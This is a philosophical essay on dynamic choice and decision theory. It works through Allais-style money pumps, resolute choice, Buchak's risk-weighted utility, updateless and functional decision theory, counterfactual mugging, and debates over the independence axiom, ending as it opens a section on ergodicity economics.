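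This doesn't show that Maya's preferences are rational. Hedden suggests that cyclic preferences are irrational for a reason unrelated to dealers. There can't be more reason to want A than B, more reason to want B than C, and more reason to want C than A, so reasons can't support all three preferences. A similar argument against Maya would have to show that her reasons for preferring the million to G can't depend on what the other 89 tickets pay, which is what the independence axiom was supposed to establish.

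### Three ways through the Allais tree

Hedden allows that someone who can't bind her later self may lack an ability that rationality requires. If Maya can bind her later self, she has another way to escape the dealer.

Like Ulysses, Maya can be naive and trust herself to follow her plan, sophisticated and take her later choices into account, or resolute and stick to the plan that was best at the outset. In the Independence Money Pump, she can pay $1 to keep D, or refuse and be offered a sure million in exchange for G if she reaches the 11% branch.

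| Maya's way of choosing | At the first offer | On the 11% branch | Resulting lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | refuses, planning to keep G | takes the million | C |
| sophisticated | pays $1 | gets no offer | D less $1 |
| resolute | refuses, planning to keep G | keeps G | D |

Maya ranks D above D less a dollar, and both above C. The naive chooser ends up with C, so she does worst by her own ranking, although she never pays the dealer. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the sophisticated chooser immune to money pumps because she never makes a plan that she will abandon. But here only she pays, spending a dollar to bind herself to D, which the resolute chooser gets for free.

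The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In *Connections* (2012), a chapter of the book's online edition, he presents it as a solution to one specific problem, which is that an agent whose way of evaluating options conflicts with expected utility theory has trouble carrying out her own plans. Resolute choice is meant to give her a pragmatically defensible way to do so. This defence has some force against a money pump, since the complaint was that Maya does worse by her own standards than she could have done, and she avoids this if she is resolute.

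The economist Mark Machina reached the same result in 1989 without relying on resolve. As Etchart (2002) notes, Machina described von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting as one where "all decisions are irrevocably made before the resolution of any uncertainty". A ranking for that setting doesn't settle what Maya should prefer after the first announcement. Separability tells her to compare the million with G as if nothing else had ever been possible. Machina thought it was a mistake to impose this on someone who cares about how the parts of a lottery combine. Such a person, he argued, should keep using her original ranking and leave in place the risks she has already borne. If *p* was the chance of reaching the decision point and Z is what she would otherwise have got, she prefers X to Y there exactly when she prefers

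*p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.

In the dealer's tree, *p* is 11% and Z is nothing, so choosing between the million and G means choosing between C and D. Maya therefore keeps G. If tickets 12–100 had each paid $1 million, she would have been choosing between A and B, and she would have taken the million. She has the same options left in both cases, but her choice depends on a risk that is now in the past.

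### Acting against a preference or changing it

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice loses its appeal once someone explains how it works. Suppose the resolute Maya is on the 11% branch, where she can have the million, and still prefers it to G. Keeping to her plan then means choosing G against her own preference, which he considers irrational. Her preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about, including the value of keeping to a plan. She might answer that carrying out the plan is better than never having made it, but she has already made it, and her alternative now is the million, which she prefers.

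If she no longer prefers the million, adopting the plan has changed her preferences, which again counts as a success for the argument. Gustafsson also objects that changing one's preferences would be a further option at the first decision point and should appear in the tree. We could then add a penalty large enough to make her reject that option, and she would be back in the original problem. He says the same about a plan that leaves her unable to accept the million. Maya's tree has no option for binding herself in advance, as Ulysses could with his rope.

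DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends time-slice rationality and questions whether resolute choosers get what they think they do. It distinguishes an intention from a commitment. If Maya could still decide to take the million, she hasn't committed herself, so she can't justify keeping G by the benefits of a commitment.

On Machina's account, Maya can instead say that she is not acting against a preference and has not changed one, because her preferences were always over whole plans. Her preference between the million and G always depended on what else might have happened. She preferred the million when it was all she stood to win, and she prefers G when the other 89 tickets pay nothing. On the 11% branch she acts on the ranking she had at the start, so she doesn't need a commitment to hold her to it.

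Gustafsson could object that Maya would take the million if someone offered her a choice between it and G, and that she can still get exactly the same things here. This objection assumes that her preferences have to depend on what she can still get, which is the separability premise. His dilemma therefore shows that resolute choice is unattractive for someone who accepts separability, but not that Maya should accept it.

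This defence works better against the argument for independence than against the one for transitivity. It works only if one plan is best at the outset, and the job candidate with cyclic preferences has no such plan. Whichever job she plans to end up with, she prefers another that was available. She may still keep the full professorship by refusing every offer, but she doesn't rank that plan above all the others.

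Maya's defence also requires her to know what she once risked. If she forgets whether tickets 12–100 paid a million or nothing, she can't apply Machina's rule. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes separability to mean that agents have no memory, but this is too strong. An agent who accepts separability may remember every risk she ever ran, but she doesn't count past risks as reasons to choose differently now.

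### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Resolute choice would let Maya keep her Allais preferences without paying the dealer, but it doesn't give her a reason to have them. Lara Buchak offers one in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Orthodox theory lets an agent decide how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. Buchak argues that it should also be up to her how much weight she gives to the chance of getting something better than the worst outcome. If O₁ is the worst outcome, O₂ the next worst, and so on, the risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery is

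REU = u(O₁) + r(chance of O₂ or better) × [u(O₂) − u(O₁)] + r(chance of O₃ or better) × [u(O₃) − u(O₂)] + …

The function r turns each probability p into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) < p for every p between 0 and 1, the agent gives possible improvements less weight than their probability, so the worse outcomes count for more.

To illustrate, let r(p) be (p + p²)/2, and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 0.88 and 1.

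| Option | Calculation | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, or the million on the 11% branch | 0.88 | 0.880 |
| B | r(0.99) × 0.88 + r(0.10) × 0.12 | 0.873 |
| C | r(0.11) × 0.88 | 0.054 |
| D | r(0.10) × 1 | 0.055 |
| G | r(10/11) × 1 | 0.868 |

Maya then prefers A to B and D to C, and on the 11% branch she prefers the million to G. She feels no disappointment. She also isn't mistaken about the odds, since r measures how much she cares about a chance, not how large she thinks it is.

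Buchak defends these preferences by appealing to means-end rationality. Maya will receive one of a lottery's possible prizes, not their average. She has to decide how much of a guaranteed minimum to give up for a chance of something better. Buchak thinks that having ends, and knowing how likely each act is to achieve them, doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer. An expected-utility maximiser answers by averaging, but Buchak sees this as one permissible attitude among several.

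Critics reply that the attitude causes trouble when choices come in sequence. Maya pays to avoid a choice she would make with better information. Buchak accepts that a risk-averse agent can rationally decline free evidence. Getting evidence is itself a gamble, because it may lead the agent to the act that turns out worse, and she gives that possibility extra weight.

A further difficulty arises even without a dealer. Suppose someone offers Maya a coin toss in which she gains 1.5 units of utility on heads and loses 1 unit on tails. With the same r, the toss is worth −1 + r(1/2) × 2.5, or about −0.06, so she declines. If she is offered two such tosses together, she has a 1/4 chance of gaining 3 units, a 1/2 chance of gaining 0.5 and a 1/4 chance of losing 2. The package is worth −2 + r(3/4) × 2.5 + r(1/4) × 2.5, or about 0.03, so she accepts.

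If he offers the tosses one after the other, the way she chooses matters again. A naive Maya takes the first toss because she plans to take both, and then declines the second. A sophisticated Maya foresees this and declines both. A resolute Maya takes both, whichever way the first coin lands.

Buchak's formula doesn't specify whether Maya should evaluate one toss, the pair or all the gambles of her life together. If she is resolute, it seems she should evaluate the widest plan she can make. But over many small independent gambles, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and a risk-averse agent who evaluates them together will accept nearly any series with a positive expected utility. If Maya plans on that scale, her choices may look much more like those of an expected-utility maximiser, and she will have fewer occasions to act on the attitude to risk that Buchak set out to defend.

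### Predicting the later choice and counting the loss

The argument against Maya may treat her later self in two different ways. When she predicts what will happen on the 11% branch, she treats the later Maya's choice as a fact she can't alter, like the number on the winning ticket. But when Gustafsson calculates her loss, he compares her result with what she would have had by refusing both offers, as though both refusals had been up to her.

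A person can predict their own later choice without thinking of the later chooser as someone else. For example, a man may keep no chocolate in the house because he knows he would eat it tonight.

The comparison is more doubtful. "Maya could have refused both offers" may mean that she could have settled both refusals at the start. On Hedden's view of options, only this sense matters, and Maya couldn't have done it if she can't bind herself. Or it may mean only that she could have refused each offer when it came, which is true because only her own preference would make her take the million. But Christensen's couple could also have turned down each bet when it came, and we don't criticise them for accepting both. The difference is that the spouses act on conflicting beliefs, while Maya bases both choices on a single ranking.

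To test whether it also matters that Maya is a single person, suppose she is married to Tom. They share an account, have the same Allais preferences over every lottery on its balance, and both accept separability. Maya answers the dealer's first offer and Tom will answer the second. She knows that Tom would take the million, so she pays the dollar, and the household loses what she would have lost alone.

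Maya and Tom never disagree. Before the announcement they both rank D above C, and on the 11% branch they would both rather have the million than G. The players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, want different things, as do the young and old nobleman. If the lost dollar shows that Maya's ranking is irrational when she is on her own, then the ranking she shares with Tom is irrational too. If it shows only that Maya couldn't settle Tom's answer for him, then her loss when she faces both offers alone can be explained the same way, since she can't settle her own later answer.

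So the two choosers can be different people, as long as one ranking guides both choices and one account bears the results. The argument also requires two separate decisions. If Maya and Tom could commit to both answers at the start, they would keep D without paying the dollar, even though their ranking would still violate independence.

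## Choosing a whole policy, and the problem of predictors

Maya and Tom would have kept their dollar if a single decision had fixed both their answers. Under updateless decision theory, every choice is part of one such decision. Someone who follows the theory finds the complete policy with the highest expected utility under the probabilities she started with, then does what that policy prescribes for her situation.

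The theory comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. Every program that runs the algorithm on that input gets the same output, so the choice of output affects what happens in all of them. Dai treats the physical universe as one of these programs. An agent who is unsure which program describes her universe gives each candidate a probability. She doesn't set any of these probabilities to zero when an input arrives, though she can ignore programs her output can't affect. Dai adopted expected utility as a placeholder, and whether choosing a policy gives any reason to keep it is a separate question.

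In the 2009 version, the agent chooses the best output for the one input she has received. Dai later noticed that her choices for different inputs can then be badly coordinated. In an example adapted from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Anna sees a coin land and asks for either $10 or $20. A predictor works out what she would have asked for after the other result, and pays her the amount she asked for only if the two requests match. Suppose the coin lands heads, and *q* is her probability that she would have asked for $10 after tails. Then asking for $10 is worth 10*q* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so she asks for $10 if *q* is above 2/3. If she would have the same belief about herself after tails, both requests are for $10, and she gets $10 when she could have had $20.

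Dai's correction, published in 2010, was to choose the whole policy at once. Anna then compares four policies, worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, and her suspicions about herself play no part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the corrected rule. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where E ranges over the ways things might go, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if she implements *f*. She does this before receiving any input. When input X arrives, she looks up what the best mapping prescribes for X and does it.

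### When updating makes no difference

In most ordinary problems, an agent who updates on her observations and then picks the best act will do exactly what the best policy prescribes. To prove this, suppose that each possible history *h* has a probability P(h), and that the agent makes one choice in it, after an observation *o*. Her policy *f* prescribes the act f(o). We assume that her policy doesn't affect the probabilities of the histories, and that the payoff in each history depends only on the act she does there. The value of the policy is then

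V(f) = Σₕ P(h) × u(h, f(o))

Now group the histories by what she observes in them. Since P(h) equals P(o) times P(h given o), we can rewrite the sum as

V(f) = Σₒ P(o) × [ Σₕ P(h given o) × u(h, f(o)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the act f(o) for someone who has conditionalised on *o*. Changing the act for one observation affects only that observation's bracket. So a policy maximises the sum exactly when it maximises every bracket with a positive P(o), which means prescribing the acts that an updating agent would choose after those observations. Observations with probability zero add nothing to the sum, so the policy may prescribe anything there.

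Dai illustrates this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability of red before each draw and receives a score that rewards accuracy. Suppose the first ball is red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of the histories that begin this way, so an agent following the policy with the best average score answers 4/9 at this point. An updating agent would give the same answer. The updateless agent gives it without revising any probabilities, because her answer after a red ball only affects her score in histories where the first ball is red.

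The proof also requires a policy's value to be a probability-weighted sum, which it isn't on Buchak's theory. This is why Maya's best plan could conflict with her later preference even though no predictor was involved.

### Counterfactual mugging

The proof fails if the payoff in one history depends on what the agent would do in another. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the standard case. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks Anna for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails.

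| Anna's policy | If tails | If heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If we write out the value of a policy as before, we get

V(f) = ½ × u(tails, f(tails)) + ½ × u(heads, f(tails))

Her act after tails appears in both terms. If she updates on tails, she drops the second term and is left choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing.

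Nesov removes the easier reasons for paying. Anna learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so she can't have signed a contract beforehand, and she will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that if the universe contains many branches, it lands tails in almost all of them and almost nobody receives the $10,000.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential theorists both refuse to pay. The evidential theorist refuses even though he takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because a favourable prediction brings Anna no money once she knows that the coin landed tails. Her paying would still be strong evidence that Omega expected her to pay. If she had known of the game earlier, an evidential theorist would have advised her, at any time before she learnt the result, to commit to paying. A causal theorist would have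 advised this only before Omega studied her, because a later commitment couldn't have changed the prediction.

Maya got into trouble because her preferences violate independence. Anna satisfies all four axioms, with dollars as her utilities, and she still can't have both dynamic consistency and separability. Her best plan before the toss was to pay, but refusing is better given the outcomes she can still reach. An expected-utility maximiser can satisfy both of Hammond's premises in the trees he considered, because what happens on one branch never depends on what the agent would do on another. With a predictor, everyone has to give up one of the premises, whatever their attitude to risk.

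Someone who refuses can at least say that she is $100 richer in the only history that happened. She can't say this in a symmetrical version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives Anna $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result. A policy of paying in both cases gains her $9,900 for certain, while refusing in both gains her nothing. Yet after heads, a causal theorist tells her to refuse, because her answer can't alter what she would have done after tails. (An evidential theorist may tell her to pay, if paying after heads is evidence that she would have paid after tails.) The Anna who sees heads and the Anna who would have seen tails are in the same position as the psychological twins, except that only one of them ever exists.

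### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The small one always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one if it predicts that you would take only the large box if you saw it full. With a perfect predictor, people who would take only the large box find it full and get $1,000,000, while those who would take both find it empty and get $1,000.

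Here the proof fails at a different step. It assumes that your policy doesn't affect the probability of what you see, but your policy does change the probability of seeing a full box. If you are someone who would take both boxes, and the predictor makes a mistake and you see the million, taking both gets you $1,001,000. Causal and evidential theorists agree that you should take both, because you can already see the million and your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

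Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he thinks you will pay him $1,000 once you are there. You have no cash and no way to commit yourself to paying later, and he reads faces well. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying. But if your policy is to keep the money and your face shows it, he will leave you in the desert.

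The predictor can be an ordinary person. *Updateless Decision Theory* makes the same point about threats. Alice says that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals a little. Under standard game theory, she should let it go, since revenge would now only leave her worse off. But if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out such threats, carrying them out can still be the better policy.

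### One computation in several places

Updateless theory needs an account of how Anna's choice and Omega's prediction are connected, since neither causes the other. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had been working on one before Dai's post. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he advised choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. He and Nate Soares later developed the idea into functional decision theory.

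Two calculators given 7 × 8 both display 56. Neither affects the other, but they agree because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares think of a decision procedure in the same way. If a predictor works out what you will do by running your procedure, the procedure runs in both your head and the predictor's. To evaluate an act, you suppose that the procedure outputs that act and let everything that depends on the output change accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, if the procedure outputs "one box", the predictor foresaw this and the million is in the opaque box. If it outputs "both", the opaque box is empty. You therefore take one box.

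According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai prefers to treat the output as evidence, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky trace its effects through something like a causal diagram. All three would advise the psychological twins to cooperate. On the functional account, the twins are one agent in the sense that they make a single decision, which has two instances and fixes both acts.

This count of decisions depends on whether two physical processes carry out the same computation. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. It computes the same answers as ours if the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, but the negatives of those answers if they use it as we do. Nothing inside the machine settles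 which description is correct. But if that calculator were a predictor, functional decision theorists would need to know whether it was running your procedure before they could tell you what to do.

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory's advice depends too much on how the prediction is made. Suppose the predictor only looks at where people were born, because people from one town mostly take one box. This predictor doesn't run your decision procedure, so functional decision theory advises taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. If the predictor then consults more and more facts about you, until it is modelling your brain in detail, the advice has to switch to one box at some point, though the predictor's accuracy may hardly have changed there. A defender could say that the connection between your procedure and the prediction comes in degrees, but would then have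 to explain how to measure it.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises a related problem. An agent who follows the theory evaluates an act by supposing that the theory recommends it, and this supposition applies to everyone who ever follows the theory. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends that he have children, and he leads a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would in his place.

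It is also unclear how to make the supposition. A procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives an output it doesn't give is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, a false supposition like this leads to a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that the agent also needs to know which other outputs to hold fixed. If the function gave a different answer in Newcomb's problem, would it also give a different answer in an unrelated problem? Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working this out.

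Schwarz suggests that a person should instead suppose that they are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. That supposition is about one person and involves no mathematical impossibility. It is also enough for the calculation in counterfactual mugging, which depends only on whether Anna would pay. His objections therefore apply more to the functional account of the link between choice and prediction than to the choice of whole policies.

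But Schwarz also rejects the policy's verdict. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once and in secret. Functional decision theorists refuse, because a reliable blackmailer leaves alone the people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since you are already being blackmailed. Whether refusers do better depends on which people we compare. If ruin costs $1 million and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, each payer loses $1, and refusers do better on average as long as he approaches fewer than one in a million of them. Among the people he has approached, payers do better by $999,999.

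He adds that someone designing an agent to resist blackmail could keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. For example, a proud man who would rather face ruin than submit has no reason to pay a blackmailer, and twins who care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own have no reason to betray each other. These changes work by giving the agents different preferences, whereas Anna's preferences in counterfactual mugging stay the same throughout.

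### Choosing as a possible simulation

Anna may be able to justify paying without giving up updating. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, then someone whom Omega asks for $100 can't be sure that she is the real Anna. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop this idea, which several earlier writers had suggested for Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think it equally likely that you are the person in front of the boxes and that you are a simulation whose answer determines what goes into them. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. So taking one box is better by

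½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

even for a causal theorist. He would take one box as long as his credence in being the simulation was above 1/1,001. In functional decision theory, you decide as though you controlled both the act and the prediction. Here you control only one of them and don't know which.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Omega needs to simulate Anna only if the coin lands heads, so it asks only the simulated Anna for money after heads and only the real Anna after tails. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, then paying has a ½ chance of causing a $10,000 prize and a ½ chance of costing $100. Its expected value is $4,950, the same as the policy's value before the toss.

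Two assumptions make this work. First, Anna must not be certain that the coin landed tails, even though Omega has told her so, because Omega tells the simulated Anna the same thing when the coin has landed heads. Second, the simulated Anna must want the real one to get the $10,000. She will never spend the money herself, and Omega may switch her off as soon as she has answered, so she has no reason to pay if she cares only about what happens to her. Anna and her simulation need a common goal, as Anna and Ben did when they lived off one account. Cooper and colleagues assume a common goal by giving the whole problem a single utility function, which depends on how the problem ends.

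The method also extends to cases where nobody runs a simulation. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that stops her forming memories and has to decide on two awakenings. Theodora reasons much like Dorothea but is more indecisive. In one version, Theodora's chance of cooperating at each awakening is what it would be if she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can then reason as if there were six simulations, three for each awakening, and one real Dorothea, and give herself a 1/7 chance of being the real one. This requires the imagined simulations to care about Dorothea's sentence and not Theodora's, which is a strange thing to suppose about part of Theodora's own reasoning.

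Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this method allows a causal theorist to choose any policy that is optimal ex ante. One condition is that the other party's behaviour must not jump when yours changes gradually. A predictor that rewarded only people who were absolutely certain to take one box would violate this condition. For some problems with such jumps, no reasonable way of assigning self-locating credences gives the right result.

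The method may also allow suboptimal policies. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) proves a similar result for agents without memory, using one particular rule for self-locating credence (the SIA of the title). Taylor notes that her condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal policy. The choice between $10 and $20 shows why. Suppose Anna expects to ask for $10 whichever way the coin lands. Whether she is real or simulated, she would get nothing by asking for $20 this time, because the two answers would differ. So she keeps asking for $10. Each answer is the best response to the other, and only someone who chooses both together has a reason to change them.

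### Acts and policies

Many philosophers would say that updateless and updateful theories don't really disagree, because they answer different questions. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory gives a special place to the moment of decision. It evaluates acts from that moment, while updateless theory evaluates policies from an earlier standpoint. MacAskill describes a version of causal decision theory that evaluates both. On this version, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though a person who cooperates is the right sort of person to be. Likewise, paying could be part of Anna's best policy even though refusing would be her best act after tails.

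Abram Demski argues against this reconciliation. His earlier paper with Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust* (2025), sketched conditions under which updateless agents keep their properties over time. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he objects to treating a decision problem as a single decision point with its beliefs and options given. He calls a function from decision points to acts a decision procedure. He defines a decision problem as something that takes a procedure, may call it at several decision points, and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. Counterfactual mugging calls Anna's procedure after tails to determine whether she pays, and calls the same procedure after heads to determine whether she would have paid. We judge a procedure by the average utility that results from putting it into the problem.

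One advantage of this definition is that it reveals when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic lesion makes people both likelier to smoke and likelier to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Causal theorists who enjoy smoking therefore smoke. But if everyone follows their advice, people smoke whether or not they have the lesion, and smoking no longer goes with cancer. A causal theorist who knows this must either disbelieve the statistics or think that they don't apply to her. Demski thinks it unfair to give a procedure false beliefs about its situation and then blame it for the result. He proposes two ways of ruling this out:

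- Observation calibration: each call to the procedure comes with an observation, and the beliefs at that decision point match the true probabilities given that observation, in the worlds that running this procedure produces. The condition doesn't apply to observations with probability zero.
- Subjective-state calibration: whenever the problem gives the procedure a certain state of belief, those beliefs match how things actually stand on the occasions when it does so. This includes occasions inside a predictor's simulation.

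Transparent Newcomb satisfies the observation condition but can violate the subjective-state condition, because the predictor may simulate someone who is certain that there is a million in front of her when there isn't. To satisfy the subjective-state condition, we have to let her be certain only that she seems to see a million, and then she must take seriously the possibility that she is a simulation. This leads back to the updateful approach of Cooper and colleagues. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two conditions may be equally general. If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, the best procedure leaves the small box and pays Omega.

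David Lewis resisted such requirements because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't fully know themselves. Demski replies that someone designing an agent has no reason to build in such flaws. But a philosopher who thinks acts and policies raise separate questions can accept the whole framework and say that average results determine which policy is best, without agreeing that they determine what Anna should do after tails.

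Demski's other argument is that an agent is essentially a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice to such a collection shouldn't set its members against one another. He compares an agent to an animal, whose parts serve common purposes and don't normally work against each other, as when a shark's skin helps it glide and its heart pumps blood. As a rough test, he suggests that a procedure involves a conflict if some other procedure would be better by the preferences of at least one decision point that the problem calls and worse by the preferences of none.

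Suppose each Anna cares only about the money she gets on her own side of the coin toss. The test then separates cases that have looked alike so far:

| Case | Change of policy | Anna after heads | Anna after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| matching requests | from $10 both times to $20 both times | +$10 | +$10 |
| symmetrical mugging | from refusing both times to paying both times | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
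| counterfactual mugging | from refusing to paying | +$10,000 | −$100 |

In the first two cases, the change is better for both Annas, so an act-by-act theory that leaves them without it puts them in conflict with each other. The act-level advice fails by the preferences of the people who receive it, so it isn't enough to reply that the theory is about a different question. In ordinary counterfactual mugging, however, the Anna who sees tails loses $100 by paying. She would be in conflict with her other self only if she still cared about what would have happened after heads.

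Demski accepts this consequence. An agent may refuse to pay if it wants utility only in the real world. He would represent such an agent as uncertain about which world it ought to care about. He takes this idea, which he describes as not fully worked out, from a variant called Geometric UDT. The shared purpose that makes Anna one agent can therefore include or exclude the history that didn't happen, and whether she should pay depends on which it does.

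### Where the original probabilities come from

Even if Anna cares about both histories, she needs to know how to weigh them. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two probabilities of ½ in Nesov's calculation come from, since she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. One answer is that the coin was fair, so she would have given each side a probability of ½ if she had thought about it before the toss. But she would also have given some probability to many other things then.

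Commenters on Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Let *p* be Anna's original probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* her probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so she should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. When she meets Omega, she learns that she hasn't met No-mega, but an updateless agent still counts what No-mega would have given her. Two people could face Omega with the same evidence, current beliefs and preferences, and updateless theory could imply that one should pay and the other should refuse because they started with different probabilities.

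Demski admits this is "a real cost" of the theory. Updateless theory specifies an optimal procedure for each problem that satisfies observation calibration, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. At a decision point the agent has only its current beliefs, so the procedure must already include the original probabilities. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the current beliefs, although causal decision theory also requires knowing what causes what.

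Hedden's proposal that there is one rational set of starting probabilities would fill the gap for those who accept it, but someone would still have to decide how much knowledge those probabilities include. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi and asks for money if the digit is odd. If Anna's original probabilities include all of mathematics and the digit is odd, the history in which she wins $10,000 had probability zero from the start, and she should refuse. If they treat the digit as equally likely to be odd or even, she should pay. Demski leaves open which mathematical truths an updateless agent should start out knowing. He considers including the original probabilities in each decision point alongside the current ones, so that the procedure would not have to supply them.

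## Whether a single policy choice needs to be coherent with anything

Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out the usual defence of expected utility, which is that anyone who violates one of the axioms is disposed to make a sequence of choices that leaves them worse off than necessary. But an updateless agent chooses one complete policy and then carries it out, so if that is her only choice, she doesn't make a sequence of choices.

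Scott Garrabrant drew a radical conclusion from this in a 2022 forum comment, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length. His argument has two premises:

1. Every argument for expected utility assumes or implies that an agent who observes something stops caring about the histories in which she would have observed something else.
2. Reflectively stable agents don't stop caring about those histories. (An agent is reflectively stable if it wouldn't replace its own way of making decisions when given the chance.)

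So those arguments give a reflectively stable agent no reason to accept independence. Garrabrant concluded that the concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake, and that decision theorists should have noticed this when they discovered updateless theories.

Counterfactual mugging shows why someone might accept the second premise. If Anna updates on the result of the coin toss, she will refuse to pay Omega after tails. But before the toss she would choose to become someone who pays, so she isn't reflectively stable.

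The first premise fits the case against Maya, which relies on separability. One could object that Maya faces no predictor, so nothing she does on the 11% branch can affect the 89% branch, and she has no reason to care about it. Garrabrant replies that he isn't claiming she must care. Critics dismiss the other branch because it is gone, but Anna has to reject that inference, so they can't take it for granted with Maya.

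An expected-utility maximiser can ignore branches that her act doesn't affect, because she values a policy as a probability-weighted sum. But Maya's critics can't assume that she should value policies this way, since that is what they want to prove.

Nesov made a simpler point in reply to Garrabrant, that coherence is a relation between decisions in several possible situations. An agent who picks a whole policy makes one decision in one situation, so there is no other decision for it to be coherent with. Handing Omega $100 looks foolish by itself, but Anna chooses it only as part of a policy.

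### Independence and separability

In counterfactual mugging, Anna gives up separability but satisfies independence, though it is easy to read Garrabrant as saying that updateless agents violate independence. She would rather lose nothing than lose $100, yet she prefers an even chance of losing $100 or winning $10,000 to getting nothing either way. This can look like a violation because mixing seems to reverse her preference. But independence concerns mixtures that share the same third lottery, and here the other half of the mixture changes too, from $10,000 to nothing. Anna satisfies the axiom because she ranks all these lotteries by their expected dollars.

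Independence restricts how an agent ranks lotteries, and separability restricts how she gets from that ranking to an act. All four combinations are possible:

| | Keeps separability | Gives up separability |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies independence | the Anna who updates and refuses Omega | the Anna who pays Omega |
| Violates independence | the sophisticated Maya, who pays the dealer $1 | the resolute Maya, who keeps D for free |

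Garrabrant's argument therefore removes a reason for accepting independence without supplying a reason to reject it. He says that an updateless agent could start from any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. Each policy yields a lottery, and she carries out the policy whose lottery she ranks highest.

*On The Independence Axiom* goes further and suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be exactly those that violate the axiom. One commenter objected that an updateless agent still obeys independence when it chooses its policy. In a later comment, the post's author seems to accept something close to this. He separates the question of how to value a probability distribution from the question of which distribution each act leads to, and thinks any answer to one can be combined with any answer to the other. If so, updateless theories can't count against independence, because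 they answer the second question and independence concerns the first.

Wei Dai also commented on the post, recalling that his theory grew partly out of doubts about the independence axiom. In 2009 he had noticed that the axiom fails for uncertainty about who or where one is, and Nesov pointed out that the problem extends to other kinds of uncertainty. Two months later Dai published his theory, using expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics. As far as he knows, nobody has yet found what should replace it.

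### The dispute over ergodicity

The post's example of a rational agent who violates independence comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters. Under this approach, an agent should maximise the growth rate of her wealth over time instead of her expected wealth.

Suppose she bets on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% of her stake if she wins and losing 40% if she loses. If she always stakes everything, her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run it almost certainly shrinks toward zero. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth each time, a win and a loss multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, the highest product for any fixed fraction.

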